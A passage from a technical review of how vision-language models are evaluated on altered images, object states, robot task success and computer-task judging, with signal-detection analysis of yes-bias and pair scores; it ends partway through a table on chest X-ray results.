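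The prompts also affect the results. In the main evaluation, they remind the model of what is usual before asking about the picture, which can make the originals easier and the altered images harder. Reasoning is also switched off wherever possible. The scores therefore come from a deliberate stress test, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and may overstate how often the same models would err on a neutral question. The benchmark also has a mode that shows a model the original and altered images together, and an extension, PriVE-Tools, that adds views such as crops and enlarged details.

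### Checking knowledge and perception first

A model can also fail on an altered picture because it doesn't recognize the subject or refuses to affirm anything absurd. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, try to rule out such causes before they blame the language prior, by which they mean answering from learned text patterns instead of the image. One of their cases is a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model has to judge a true and a false statement in each of four tests:

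- Knowledge: with an ordinary picture, does the statue normally hold a torch or a sword?
- Perception: with the altered picture, does it show the statue, and does it show an umbrella?
- Willingness to contradict common sense: with the altered picture and a sentence explaining that the statue holds a sword, which object does it hold?
- Language prior: with the altered picture alone, which object does it hold?

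A model passes a test only if it judges both statements correctly, so it cannot pass by always answering "true". The last test counts only if the model has passed the other three:

language-prior score = cases passed in all four tests ÷ cases passed in the first three

A higher score means the model relies less on the prior. GPT-4 wrote 550 cases, and three reviewers accepted 421 of them by majority vote. An image generator then drew 12 pictures for each accepted case. After the reviewers checked the pictures, 302 cases with 2,274 altered images remained.

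The results are from 2024. The first column of figures covers every case, and the second covers only those in which the model had passed the earlier tests.

| Model | Altered pictures, all cases | Altered pictures, earlier tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4V | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 65.5% | 79.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 46.7% | 58.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.9% | 42.0% |
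| InstructBLIP-7B | 21.0% | 14.6% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B score equally badly in the first column. Excluding cases where the model failed an earlier test doubles LLaVA's score, so many of its errors had causes other than expectation. InstructBLIP's score falls because some of its correct answers came from the excluded cases. A model that doesn't know what the statue usually holds, for example, has no expectation to overcome. The adjusted scores rest on few cases. Based on the published pass rates, at most about 74 of the 302 cases reached the last test for LLaVA-1.5-13B and about 50 for InstructBLIP-7B.

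The perception test also checks only whether the model recognizes the statue, not whether it can make out the sword. A model that sees the statue but mistakes the sword for a torch would pass the first three tests, and its failure in the last would be wrongly counted as reliance on the language prior. Asking about the sword in a picture cropped to leave out the statue would show whether the model can make out the sword.

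ViLP, a benchmark by Luo and colleagues (2025), uses three pictures per question. The expected answer is correct for one picture, and a different unexpected answer is correct for each of the other two. A model that always gives the expected answer gets one of the three right. With only one unexpected picture, a model could learn to reject the obvious answer and guess the alternative. Vo and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result on the unexpected pictures, at 70.0%. They object that some questions have no clear answer. If a picture shows a horse with humps and the question is which animal stores fat in its humps, it is debatable whether "horse" is correct.

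An earlier benchmark, HallusionBench (2024), combined yes-or-no questions with 181 manually altered images. GPT-4V had the best listed score, 31.4%. Many of the questions mentioned the usual fact, so an error could come from the wording or from what the model knew about the subject. Vo and colleagues wrote neutral questions to avoid this. When they did name the subject, for example by writing "Nike shoe" instead of "shoe", the accuracy of two models fell from 18.4% to 13.7%. But in CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference, so recognizing the subject in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the usual answer.

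### Does a wrong answer mean that the model did not look?

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may not have used the picture, but it may also have miscounted, failed to make out the extra leg, or detected something odd and still given the usual number.

Poor counting is hard to rule out as the cause of these errors. Perfect scores on ordinary pictures don't show that a model can count, since it can give the number of legs on a dog from memory. Alzahrani and colleagues instead look at which wrong answers models give. In their multiple-choice test, 77% of the wrong answers were the usual number, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. When models could write any number, the share was still about 74%.

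This is good evidence of a pull toward the usual number, but it doesn't measure the pull's strength exactly. The usual number is often only one away from the correct one, so an ordinary miscount can look like an error caused by the pull. In VLMBias, every altered animal has one extra leg. CounterCount also includes larger changes, such as three tails on an animal that should have one, where a miscount is less likely to land on the usual number. But accuracy on its altered images fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more, so counting ability clearly matters too.

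Removing the background gives a rough idea of how the two causes combine. When Vo and colleagues removed the altered object's surroundings in VLMBias images, the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, and accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%. Accuracy thus rose only about half as much as usual answers fell. The remaining answers, which were neither usual nor correct, rose from about 7% to 27%, so the models still often miscounted when there was less to remind them of the usual number.

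Training results fit the same mixed explanation. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two small Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals, then between 22% and 35% after training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Gains on other objects were smaller and less consistent. The training may have taught the models to count legs, or merely made them less likely to say "four".

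Low resolution explains less of the models' poor accuracy. Tripling the width of the VLMBias images, from 384 to 1,152 pixels, raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.8% of the time. Moondream-2B, a small VLM that marks each object it counts, reached 74.4% on the same animals, so the pictures contain enough detail for at least one VLM, though other models' image encoders may not preserve it. Models did far worse on car logos (0.4%) than on the larger shoe logos (17.6%), which suggests that some details were too small for them.

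The possibility of a reasonable bet follows from probability theory:

odds of five legs after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

To take invented numbers, suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and this picture is 100 times as likely to look as it does if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds are still about 100 to 1 in favor of four, so a model that correctly took both numbers into account would answer "four". People do something similar when they see a picture only briefly. After 0.2 seconds, they counted correctly for half of the altered animals and gave the usual number for about a third.

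Warning a model that pictures may be altered should change such a bet. With even odds that a picture was altered, the same evidence would favor five legs by 100 to 1. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that "some images are digitally altered" and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on altered images rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. So most of the errors were probably not bets of this kind, unless the warning had little effect on the odds the models used.

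Vo and colleagues also told two models that the animal had an unusual number of legs, after showing them labeled examples with four and five. This makes "four" unlikely to be right for any mammal. For o4-mini, the share of usual answers fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. In almost four out of five cases, it gave some other wrong number, so it followed the hint but still could not count the legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but this doesn't show that it counted, because a model that copied "five" from the example every time would have been right for 75% of the animals.

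Vo and colleagues also tested whether the image encoder of a small LLaVA-OneVision model captures the extra leg. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals, and it was right 95.3% of the time. Yet the full model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. If the classifier really used the legs, the encoder's output contained the difference and the full model failed to use it. But if only the images of five-legged animals had been edited, the classifier may have relied on traces of the editing instead.

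The same experiment included plain rectangles, which have no usual number. The classifier told four from five almost perfectly, while the full model was right only 65.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The full model was therefore poor at counting even when it had no usual number to expect, and it did worse on animals.

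## Can models tell a wrong state or a failed task from a right one?

Five-legged dogs are so rare that a model can usually answer a question about how many legs a dog has from memory. General knowledge helps less with many questions about state, because both answers are common. A cabinet may be open or closed, and robots often fail at tasks, so the answer depends more on the image. Most of the evidence on state comes from recordings of real changes rather than edited images.

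Models tested in 2024 were much better at recognizing an object than its state. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) took frames from instructional videos and gave models ten descriptions of each to choose from, such as "whole apple" and "peeled apple". Four models that match images with texts instead of writing answers chose a description with the right object for 91% to 97% of the frames, but one with the right state for only 60% to 63%. State accuracy fell to between 37% and 56% when some of the wrong descriptions were deliberately close to the right one, such as "an apple that is cut" for a whole apple. On a hand-checked subset, cropping the image to the object barely changed most scores, so a cluttered background was probably not the main problem. LLaVA-Mistral-7B, which writes answers, scored 77% on that subset with the ordinary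 descriptions and 66% with the closer ones.

### Two moments from one video

Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, built a stricter test from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. They picked 404 pairs of frames by hand, so both images in each pair are recorded. One pair might show a slightly opened door and a fully opened one. Each pair comes with three tasks:

- State: the model sees one frame and chooses between two descriptions, then does the same for the other frame.
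- Retrieval: the model reads one description and chooses between the two frames, then does the same for the other description.
- Change: the model sees both frames and chooses one of four descriptions of what happened between them.

A model passes a pair only if all five answers are correct. Guessing would pass (1/2)⁴ × 1/4 = 1.56% of pairs, or about six of the 404. The models tested are all old now. Five of the six open models passed between one and eight pairs, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, passed 22 (5.4%). Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 25 (6.2%) and GPT-4o passed 44 (10.9%).

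The combined score is so low partly because a model must pass all three tasks on the same pair, and GPT-4o's results on each are mediocre. It got both state answers right for 32.7% of pairs, both retrieval answers for 50.5% and the change for 45.0%. If success on each task were independent of the others, it would pass all three for 7.4% of pairs.

The state task alone is more informative. If A is the accuracy on single frames and P is the pair score, then

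pairs with exactly one correct answer = 2 × (A − P)

This gives the following breakdown:

| Model | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 62.9% | 4.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 31.2% | 65.3% | 3.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 30.4% | 52.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 70.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 25.7% | 61.6% | 12.6% |
| NVILA-8B | 22.5% | 73.0% | 4.5% |
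| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 21.0% | 66.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.3% | 56.4% | 25.2% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

A model that gets exactly one frame in a pair right has normally chosen the same description for both. GPT-4o did this for almost two thirds of the pairs. In the rest, it was right about both frames seven times as often as it was wrong about both. Similarly, the picture influenced the older models' answers on BEAF, but often not enough to change them. In the retrieval task, NVILA-8B got exactly one answer right for 99% of pairs, so it almost always chose the same frame whatever the description was, although its 50% accuracy alone would look like guessing.

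Ukai and colleagues also checked whether a model that gives the same answer for both frames still assigns that answer different probabilities. They compared the probability of answer A for each frame and assigned A to the frame where it was higher, which made both answers right for 73.8% of pairs. As with the invented margins for the two ovens, the order can be correct even when both values fall on the same side of the cut-off.

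They conclude that most failures arise in the model's last step, which turns its internal numbers into word probabilities. This conclusion is too strong because the new rule always gives the two frames different answers, so guessing would succeed for 50% of pairs, not 25%. The result shows that the models' probabilities contain some usable information about state, but not that a model distinguished the frames in 74% of the pairs.

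GPT-4o's pair score on the state task was lower for slight differences (22.3%) than for larger ones (39.3%). Ukai and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on superficial cues, but people also find larger differences easier. Testing people on the same pairs would show how many of the slight differences are clear. GPT-4o also passed all three tasks more often for pairs that differed in position or arrangement (17.4%) than for pairs that differed in function, such as a light being on or off (5.6%).

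### Did the robot finish the task?

More recent models have a similar problem judging whether robots have completed a task. *FailBench* contains 2,197 robot attempts at tasks such as stacking, inserting and folding, from twelve collections of real recordings and two of simulated ones. A model receives the instruction and a video or a few frames, then judges whether the attempt succeeded. The outcome labels come from the original collections, and the researchers checked about a quarter of the cases by hand.

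Most of the 1,176 failures were real accidents of robot operation or simulation:

| How the failure came about | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, during the attempt | 848 | 72% |
| Staged by a person or a script | 168 | 14% |
| Constructed afterwards from existing recordings | 100 | 9% |
| Not documented | 60 | 5% |

The researchers tested 13 models, eight of which are in the table. The first three columns give balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. The last column gives the share of 30 scripted household failures that each model recognized as failures.

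| Model | Average | Staged grasping and placement errors | Assembly | Household failures recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% | 95% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69% | 90% | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 85% | 54% | 53% |
| Guardian | 63% | 70% | 53% | 30% |
| RoboReward-8B | 62% | 82% | 50% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 53% | 50% | 51% | 23% |
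| RoboFAC-7B | 51% | 53% | 50% | 100% |

Even the best model was wrong about roughly one attempt in four. On assembly, no model did much better than guessing. Success there can depend on whether a peg is fully inserted, a detail that may occupy only a few dozen pixels. The researchers suggest that these cases were hard because the parts are small or because the models lacked knowledge of the particular assembly board. They also argue that the visible evidence matters more than the type of robot or task. The large gap between columns fits this, but the collections also differ in their cameras, tasks and labeling rules.

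The models did well on one set of staged failures, but Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of the 30 scripted household failures as successes. In a second run with more settings fixed, it accepted 13 of the same 30, so this small set is not a reliable way to rank models.

Five models trained to judge robot attempts, including Guardian, RoboReward-8B and RoboFAC-7B, all scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, though for two of them the difference was less than half a point. In one set, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its published accuracy of 80.6% came from a test in which 79.7% of attempts had failed, so a model that called every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well.

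To find out why models accept failed attempts, the researchers read some of Gemma-4-31B's reasoning. They report that the reasoning often identified the exact point in doubt, but the model still answered "success". In one attempt, a toy ended up at the mouth of a drawer. The reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer to it. In another attempt, grapes seemed to be in the robot's grip from one camera angle, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model again answered "success".

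This account is based on the researchers' reading of selected examples. They followed no fixed procedure, looked at only a small share of the errors and don't claim statistical support for any of these observations. The account therefore doesn't establish how often Gemma-4-31B answers "success" despite doubts in its own output, or whether other models do the same. One could test this by counting how often doubts appear in the output, and which verdict follows them, in both failed and successful attempts. If "success" follows nearly every doubt in both cases, the doubts have little effect on the verdict.

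Gemma-4-31B wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning before wrong answers and 1,464 before right ones, so its errors don't come simply from writing too little. Harder cases may prompt longer reasoning, so the difference doesn't show that length causes errors.

A VLM that makes such errors can still be useful as a monitor. In *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looks at a simulated robot's camera image about every five seconds and decides whether to continue, move on to the next step or recover from a failure. On tasks that require common sense, the robot succeeded 54.4% of the time, compared with 11.1% when the same action model worked alone. With the VLM but without the additional vision and grasping tools, it succeeded 44.4% of the time. But the VLM also planned the steps and reworded the instructions, so these gains don't measure how well it recognized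 failures.

### When a screenshot lacks the evidence

A computer task can leave the final screen looking the same whether it succeeded or failed. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 321 recorded runs in desktop programs. Only 40 of the tasks can typically be judged from the screen. Another 89 depend on hidden settings, and 192 depend on the contents of a file, such as a spreadsheet or an exported image. A script written for each task determines the correct answer.

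The first four judges in this table see only screenshots. The last three use Shi and colleagues' method, which also lets a model inspect the computer. The false-yes rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | 47.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ZeroGUI | 67.6% | 55.6% | 18.7% |
| DigiRL | 78.5% | 64.3% | 5.3% |
| DistRL | 78.8% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
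| Inspection with Qwen3.6-35B | 85.0% | 79.6% | 9.8% |
| Inspection with GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 76.2% | 5.1% |
| Inspection with GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 77.6% | 4.7% |

None of the judges was biased toward yes. DistRL rejected 59 of 171 successful runs but accepted only 9 of 150 failed ones, and WebRL rejected almost everything. These results differ from those of *VeriCUA*, where the false-yes rates were mostly higher. A judge's bias toward yes or no therefore seems to depend on the tasks, the instructions and the cut-off as well as the model.

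Some of the wrong rejections were due to missing evidence in the screenshots, not failures of perception. In one run, a command had correctly updated a spreadsheet, but the open window still showed the old values. GPT-5.5 scored the run zero when it saw only the screenshots. In another, the task was to stop Chrome from opening a certain website at startup. The browser's files no longer contained the address, but the settings page looked the same as before, and the model scored the run 0.10.

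The cut-off also affects which scores count as errors. Shi and colleagues count a run as accepted only if its score is above 0.8. One task was to hide the controls of the VLC media player and make the change permanent. The last screenshot showed that the controls were gone, but not whether VLC had saved the setting. GPT-5.5 gave a score of 0.75, which is reasonable given the evidence it had, but this counted as a rejection and therefore an error.

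In the inspection method, the model first lists the conditions that the finished task must meet. It then checks each one by running commands, reading files or clicking through the program. The score is the share of conditions met:

score = conditions met ÷ all conditions

A run passes if it scores above 0.8, so with five or fewer conditions it must meet all of them. With six, it can miss one and still pass, since 5/6 is 0.83. The rule can therefore accept an unfinished task even if the model checks every condition correctly.

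Inspection raised accuracy from 78.5% to 86.9% with GPT-5.5, by 9.1 points with GPT-5.4, and by 6.2 points with Qwen3.6-35B. In a separate comparison with human judgments of 100 runs, the GPT-5.5 version accepted none of the 71 failed runs and rejected 6 of the 29 successful ones. Much of the apparent poor judgment in a screenshot test can therefore come from the choice of evidence, and a negative image tests vision fairly only if the wrong state is visible in it.

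### Finding mistakes in cooking videos

The most favorable results come from recorded cooking videos. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose VLM a video and a numbered list of the recipe's steps. The model had no training on the recipes and saw no examples of mistakes. Their method, ZeProM, has the model divide the video into actions, match each to a step, then mark the actions that contain a mistake and explain what went wrong.

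The evaluation used two sets of first-person videos, EgoPER with five recipes and CaptainCook4D with 24. On EgoPER, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models reached an average error detection accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 79.7% for the best system trained on labeled videos of these recipes. The Qwen model did better on every recipe except oatmeal. On CaptainCook4D, it scored 69.0%, below the best trained system's 72.3%.

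These results show that a current VLM can find many real mistakes without special training, but not that it finds them reliably. On a stricter measure, which requires the model to identify when a mistake happens as well as detect it, the VLM's average F1 on EgoPER was 41.0%, still higher than the best trained system's 39.0%. When a cook left out a step, the VLM was a few points less accurate than the best trained system.

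The good results on cooking videos are consistent with the poor ones on frame pairs and robots. A cooking video shows how a state came about, and the recipe specifies what should have happened, so the model can detect someone adding the wrong ingredient without having to judge the finished dish. The Qwen3.5 model is also much larger and newer than the open models in STATUS Bench.

### Generated wrong states

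There is little evidence from generated images and videos of wrong states. Two projects from 2026 show how to make such material, and one also shows how models rate it.

Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, present PIE-V, a method for adding mistakes to recordings of people who performed a task correctly. They used it to add 102 mistakes and 27 corrections to 50 recordings of 17 tasks, such as making coffee or installing a bicycle wheel. In the altered videos, the person may skip, add or replace a step, do two in the wrong order, or carry one out badly. In one example, someone spills milk while making a latte, then cleans up and pours again. PIE-V uses a video generator to make the replacement clips and joins them to the real footage.

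PIE-V is designed to place mistakes where people are likely to make them. It gives each step t a load between 0 and 1, based on how long and how complicated the step is, and chooses a place for a mistake with the weight

w(t) = (0.15 + 0.85 × load(t)) × m

Here m is higher for parts of the task where people tend to make more mistakes. Within a part, a step with the highest possible load is almost seven times as likely to be chosen as one with the lowest (1 ÷ 0.15). A language model then rewrites the steps that follow, and another checks that the sequence still makes sense.

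This second stage matters because a wrong state affects what should appear later in the video. If a person never pours the water, a full cup in a later frame would contradict the mistake. A single edited image doesn't have this problem. Loginova and Keller therefore have people rate whether states stay consistent, along with how natural each mistake looks and how easy it would be to miss. These ratings measure the quality of the videos, not how well a VLM detects the mistakes.

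*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well VLMs judge the output of other AI models. Its benchmark, FOCUS, includes generated wrong images. To make them, Gemini 3 Pro Image first drew a correct picture for a prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an instruction to introduce an error, which Gemini 3 Pro Image carried out. People checked the results and kept 1,844 wrong images. In 100 of these, an object is in the wrong state, such as ice that should have melted. FOCUS also contains 519 harmless edits, which change the picture without making it fit the prompt worse.

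Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B judged the images. The table shows the range across these four VLMs. Lower is better in the first column and higher is better in the second.

| Method | Judge misses the error | Harmless edit makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Score one image | 46–55% | 55–68% |
| Score one image on listed criteria | 33–47% | 43–60% |
| Score one image next to a correct one | 22–30% | 30–36% |
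| Choose the better of two images | 32–36% | 20–35% |
| Choose the better of two on listed criteria | 18–26% | 11–19% |

When a judge scored one image at a time without listed criteria, it gave about half of the wrong images the same score as the correct ones. A different score doesn't necessarily mean the judge detected the error, because harmless edits also changed the score in 32% to 45% of cases. For each judge, errors changed the score only 9 to 14 percentage points more often than harmless edits did. Mistral-Small-4-119B showed a similar pattern in the X-ray audit.

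The judges did better when comparing two images, but they usually picked one as better even when both were equally good. This method also needs a correct image, and a robot that has just finished a task may not have one unless someone supplies a reference frame.

The harmless edits serve as a useful control because the same image generator made them. Judges that reacted only to traces of editing would have treated both kinds of edits alike. But the test was harder than everyday judging because the checkers removed errors that were too obvious. The checkers also saw both images side by side, so some errors they kept may be barely visible in a single image.

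FOCUS offers only indirect evidence on questions about state. Khan and colleagues group the 100 state failures with other physical errors, such as shadows that point toward the light. This group was the hardest of the four, both for scoring single images and for choosing between two, but there is no separate result for the state failures. The judges also rated images from 1 to 5 instead of answering a question about the state. A model might correctly say that the ice in a picture has not melted and still give the picture a high score for its overall quality. Asking "Has the ice melted?" about both the correct and the edited image would give a pair score for state.

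## Which scores separate seeing the change from a habit of saying yes?

A low score on matched images can mean that a model doesn't see the change, or that it sees the change but still says yes. Knowing what a model would score without using the images helps to tell these two cases apart. This table assumes that every positive image has a matching negative one.

| Strategy | Accuracy | F1 | Pair score |
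|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Always no | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Unlike accuracy and F1, the pair score is zero both for always answering yes and for always answering no. A coin toss scores higher, even though it also ignores the image. A model that ignores the image and says yes with probability p gets both images of a pair right with probability p × (1 − p), which is 25% if p is 50% but only 9% if p is 90%. The pair score therefore depends on the model's tendency to say yes as well as on its perception.

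### Limits on the pair score

Let H be the hit rate and C the correct-rejection rate, the share of negative images for which the model correctly answers no. These two rates set limits on the pair score:

H + C − 1 ≤ pair score ≤ the smaller of H and C

The upper limit holds because both answers in a pair have to be right. The lower limit applies when no two errors fall in the same pair. In the first section's oven example, the model made one error on ten closed doors and four on ten open ones. If the images were matched, the five errors could fall in five different pairs, for a pair score of 50%. If the closed-door error fell in the same pair as an open-door error, the score would be 60%.

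A very high yes rate also limits the pair score. Chan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes more than 90% of the time on three paired benchmarks where about half of the correct answers are yes. Its false-yes rate must then be at least about 80%, so its pair score cannot be much above 20%, however well it detects the differences between images.

On BEAF, the test that removes objects from photographs, LLaVA-v1.5-13B had a hit rate of 96.4% and a correct-rejection rate of 27.8%. Those rates meant its pair score had to be between 24.2% and 27.8%, and it was 24.3%. All six models that Moon and colleagues tested scored within about a percentage point of their lower limits. A model can score above its limit only by getting both images of some pairs wrong, which rarely happens if removing an object almost always weakens the evidence for it. BEAF's pair score is therefore nearly the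 same as the hit rate minus the false-yes rate.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes perception and the habit of saying yes with separate numbers. It assumes that each picture gives the observer some amount of evidence for yes. If the question is whether an oven door is closed, pictures of closed doors give more evidence on average than pictures of open ones. The amount varies within each group, so the amounts form two overlapping bell curves. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off.

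Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the centers. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-yes rate F (which is 1 − C):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about 2 for 98% and about −1 for 16%. The formulas follow from placing the center of the positive curve at d′/2 and the center of the other curve at −d′/2. H is the share of the positive curve above the cut-off c, so z(H) = d′/2 − c. F is the share of the other curve above the same cut-off, so z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Therefore, z(H) − z(F) = d′ and z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

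A d′ of zero means the model answers yes equally often to positive and negative images. A negative c means a bias toward answering yes, and a positive c means a bias toward answering no. In this table, d′ stays at 1.2 and only c changes.

| c | Hit rate | False-yes rate | Accuracy | Lowest possible pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% | 45% |
| −0.6 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 38% |
| −1.2 | 96% | 73% | 62% | 24% |

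The criterion is also more informative than the yes rate alone. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) measures bias on POPE as the absolute difference between the yes rate and 50%. That difference shrinks when perception improves, even if the criterion stays the same. With c at −0.5, the yes rate on a balanced test is 69% if d′ is 0 and 53% if d′ is 4.

The theory is useful only if a model's habit can change while its sensitivity stays about the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on text-only language models. Attempts to change their bias mainly moved the criterion, and sensitivity stayed approximately constant. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two text models with opposite habits. On a test of when to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 65% and 64%, but gemma-2-9b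 rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini often used it when it shouldn't have.

### BEAF's results in these terms

The d′ and c values in this table were calculated for this report from the yes rates that Moon and colleagues published for BEAF. They did not calculate either measure.

| Model | Yes before → after removal | Pair score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 83.9% → 31.6% | 52.7% | 1.47 | −0.26 |
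| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.8% → 51.9% | 33.5% | 0.98 | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 93.9% → 61.4% | 32.6% | 1.26 | −0.92 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 96.7% → 72.1% | 24.6% | 1.25 | −1.21 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 96.4% → 72.2% | 24.3% | 1.21 | −1.19 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 95.5% → 84.7% | 11.1% | 0.67 | −1.36 |

InstructBLIP-7B has the second-best pair score but only the fifth-best sensitivity (d′). It beats LLaVA-v1.5-13B on the pair score, 33.5% to 24.3%, because it says yes less readily, even though its d′ is lower (0.98 compared with 1.21). The pair score alone therefore doesn't separate perception from a habit of saying yes. Shikra has both the highest sensitivity and the weakest habit of saying yes, so the weaker habit alone doesn't explain its lead on the pair score.

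These values depend on the assumption that the evidence varies equally among positive and negative images (equal variance). Edited images may violate this assumption, since some removals are obvious and others leave traces. If the evidence varied about 1.4 times as much among the negative images, LLaVA-v1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B could have the same sensitivity and differ only in their cut-offs. The comparison between InstructBLIP-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B depends less on the assumption. Their pair scores are almost equal, and the evidence would have to vary more than twice as much among the negative images to cancel LLaVA's advantage in sensitivity.

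There is also a rival account. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) contrasts signal detection with threshold theory, in which an observer either detects something or doesn't. In a simple version, the model recognizes the state in a share D of all images and guesses in the rest, saying yes with probability g:

H = D + (1 − D) × g

F = (1 − D) × g

If detection is all-or-nothing, H − F equals D, so BEAF's pair score would measure almost nothing but perception, and InstructBLIP-7B really would see better than LLaVA-v1.5-13B. But the answer probabilities fit graded evidence better. When Lan and colleagues blacked out an object, the margin in favor of yes usually shrank but did not fall below zero, and an all-or-nothing detector would not be expected to produce such intermediate values.

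In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to 18 more recent open VLMs. They asked each model whether two animal photographs showed the same individual. The criterion was negative for 17 of the models, and it became more negative as the pairs got harder.

On randomly chosen pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a higher average d′ than InternVL3.5-30B-A3B (0.66 vs. 0.57) but lower accuracy (55.9% vs. 61.2%). In the hardest set, different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different. On that set, seventeen models had a negative d′, meaning they said "same" more often for different animals than for the same one, apparently because they were judging by general resemblance.

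Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, Rayeed and colleagues applied a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total. A model that says yes to all ten positive and all ten negative images then has a yes rate of 10.5/11, or 95.5%, on both sets, and a d′ of zero. When rates are near 0% or 100%, d′ is still sensitive to one or two answers, so many images are needed.

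### When failures are rare

Most tests described so far have about as many negative cases as positive ones, but in a factory or a kitchen most scenes may be in order. Suppose a checker answers the question "Is everything in order?" for 1,000 scenes, 50 of which show failures. A checker that always says yes is 95% accurate but catches none of the failures. A second checker catches 40 of them and raises 19 false alarms. It makes 29 errors, so its accuracy is 97.1%, only 2.1 points higher.

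| | Always yes | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 97.1% |
| F1, counting "in order" as the positive class | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| F1, counting "failure" as the positive class | 0% | 73.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| Failures among accepted scenes | 5.0% | 1.1% |

A third checker that caught all 50 failures but raised 60 false alarms would be 94% accurate, which is lower than the accuracy of one that passes everything without looking. The numbers of failures caught and false alarms are more useful here than accuracy.

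The rarity of failures also affects which criterion is best. Under the equal-variance assumption, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share of failures × cost of a wrong yes) ÷ (share in order × cost of a wrong no)]

The second checker's d′ is about 2.9. When almost everything is in order and both errors are equally bad, its best c is about −1.0, so a tendency to say yes is sensible. If a missed failure is instead 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is about zero. On a balanced test where both errors are equally bad, the best c is exactly zero, and a tendency toward either answer lowers accuracy.

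### Scores that don't depend on a cut-off

If a model's answer probabilities are available, a tester can measure how well they separate the two kinds of image without choosing a cut-off. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for their X-ray questions. They took the five most probable first tokens and computed

P(yes) = probability of all forms of "yes" ÷ probability of all forms of "yes" and "no"

The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the curve of hit rate against false-yes rate as the cut-off for a yes varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher P(yes) than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and adding the same amount to every yes-or-no margin doesn't change it.

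*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (Erickson and Salehi, 2026) shows how much the choice of score matters. Models answered 11 yes-or-no questions about each of 500 chest X-rays, such as whether a breathing tube was in an abnormal position. On average, yes was the correct answer only 13% of the time. Clef is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that its developers retrained to give a probability for each option. The balanced accuracies below are converted from a published scale on which chance performance scores zero.

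| | Yes rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | 2.7% | 87.1% | 55% | 81.2% |
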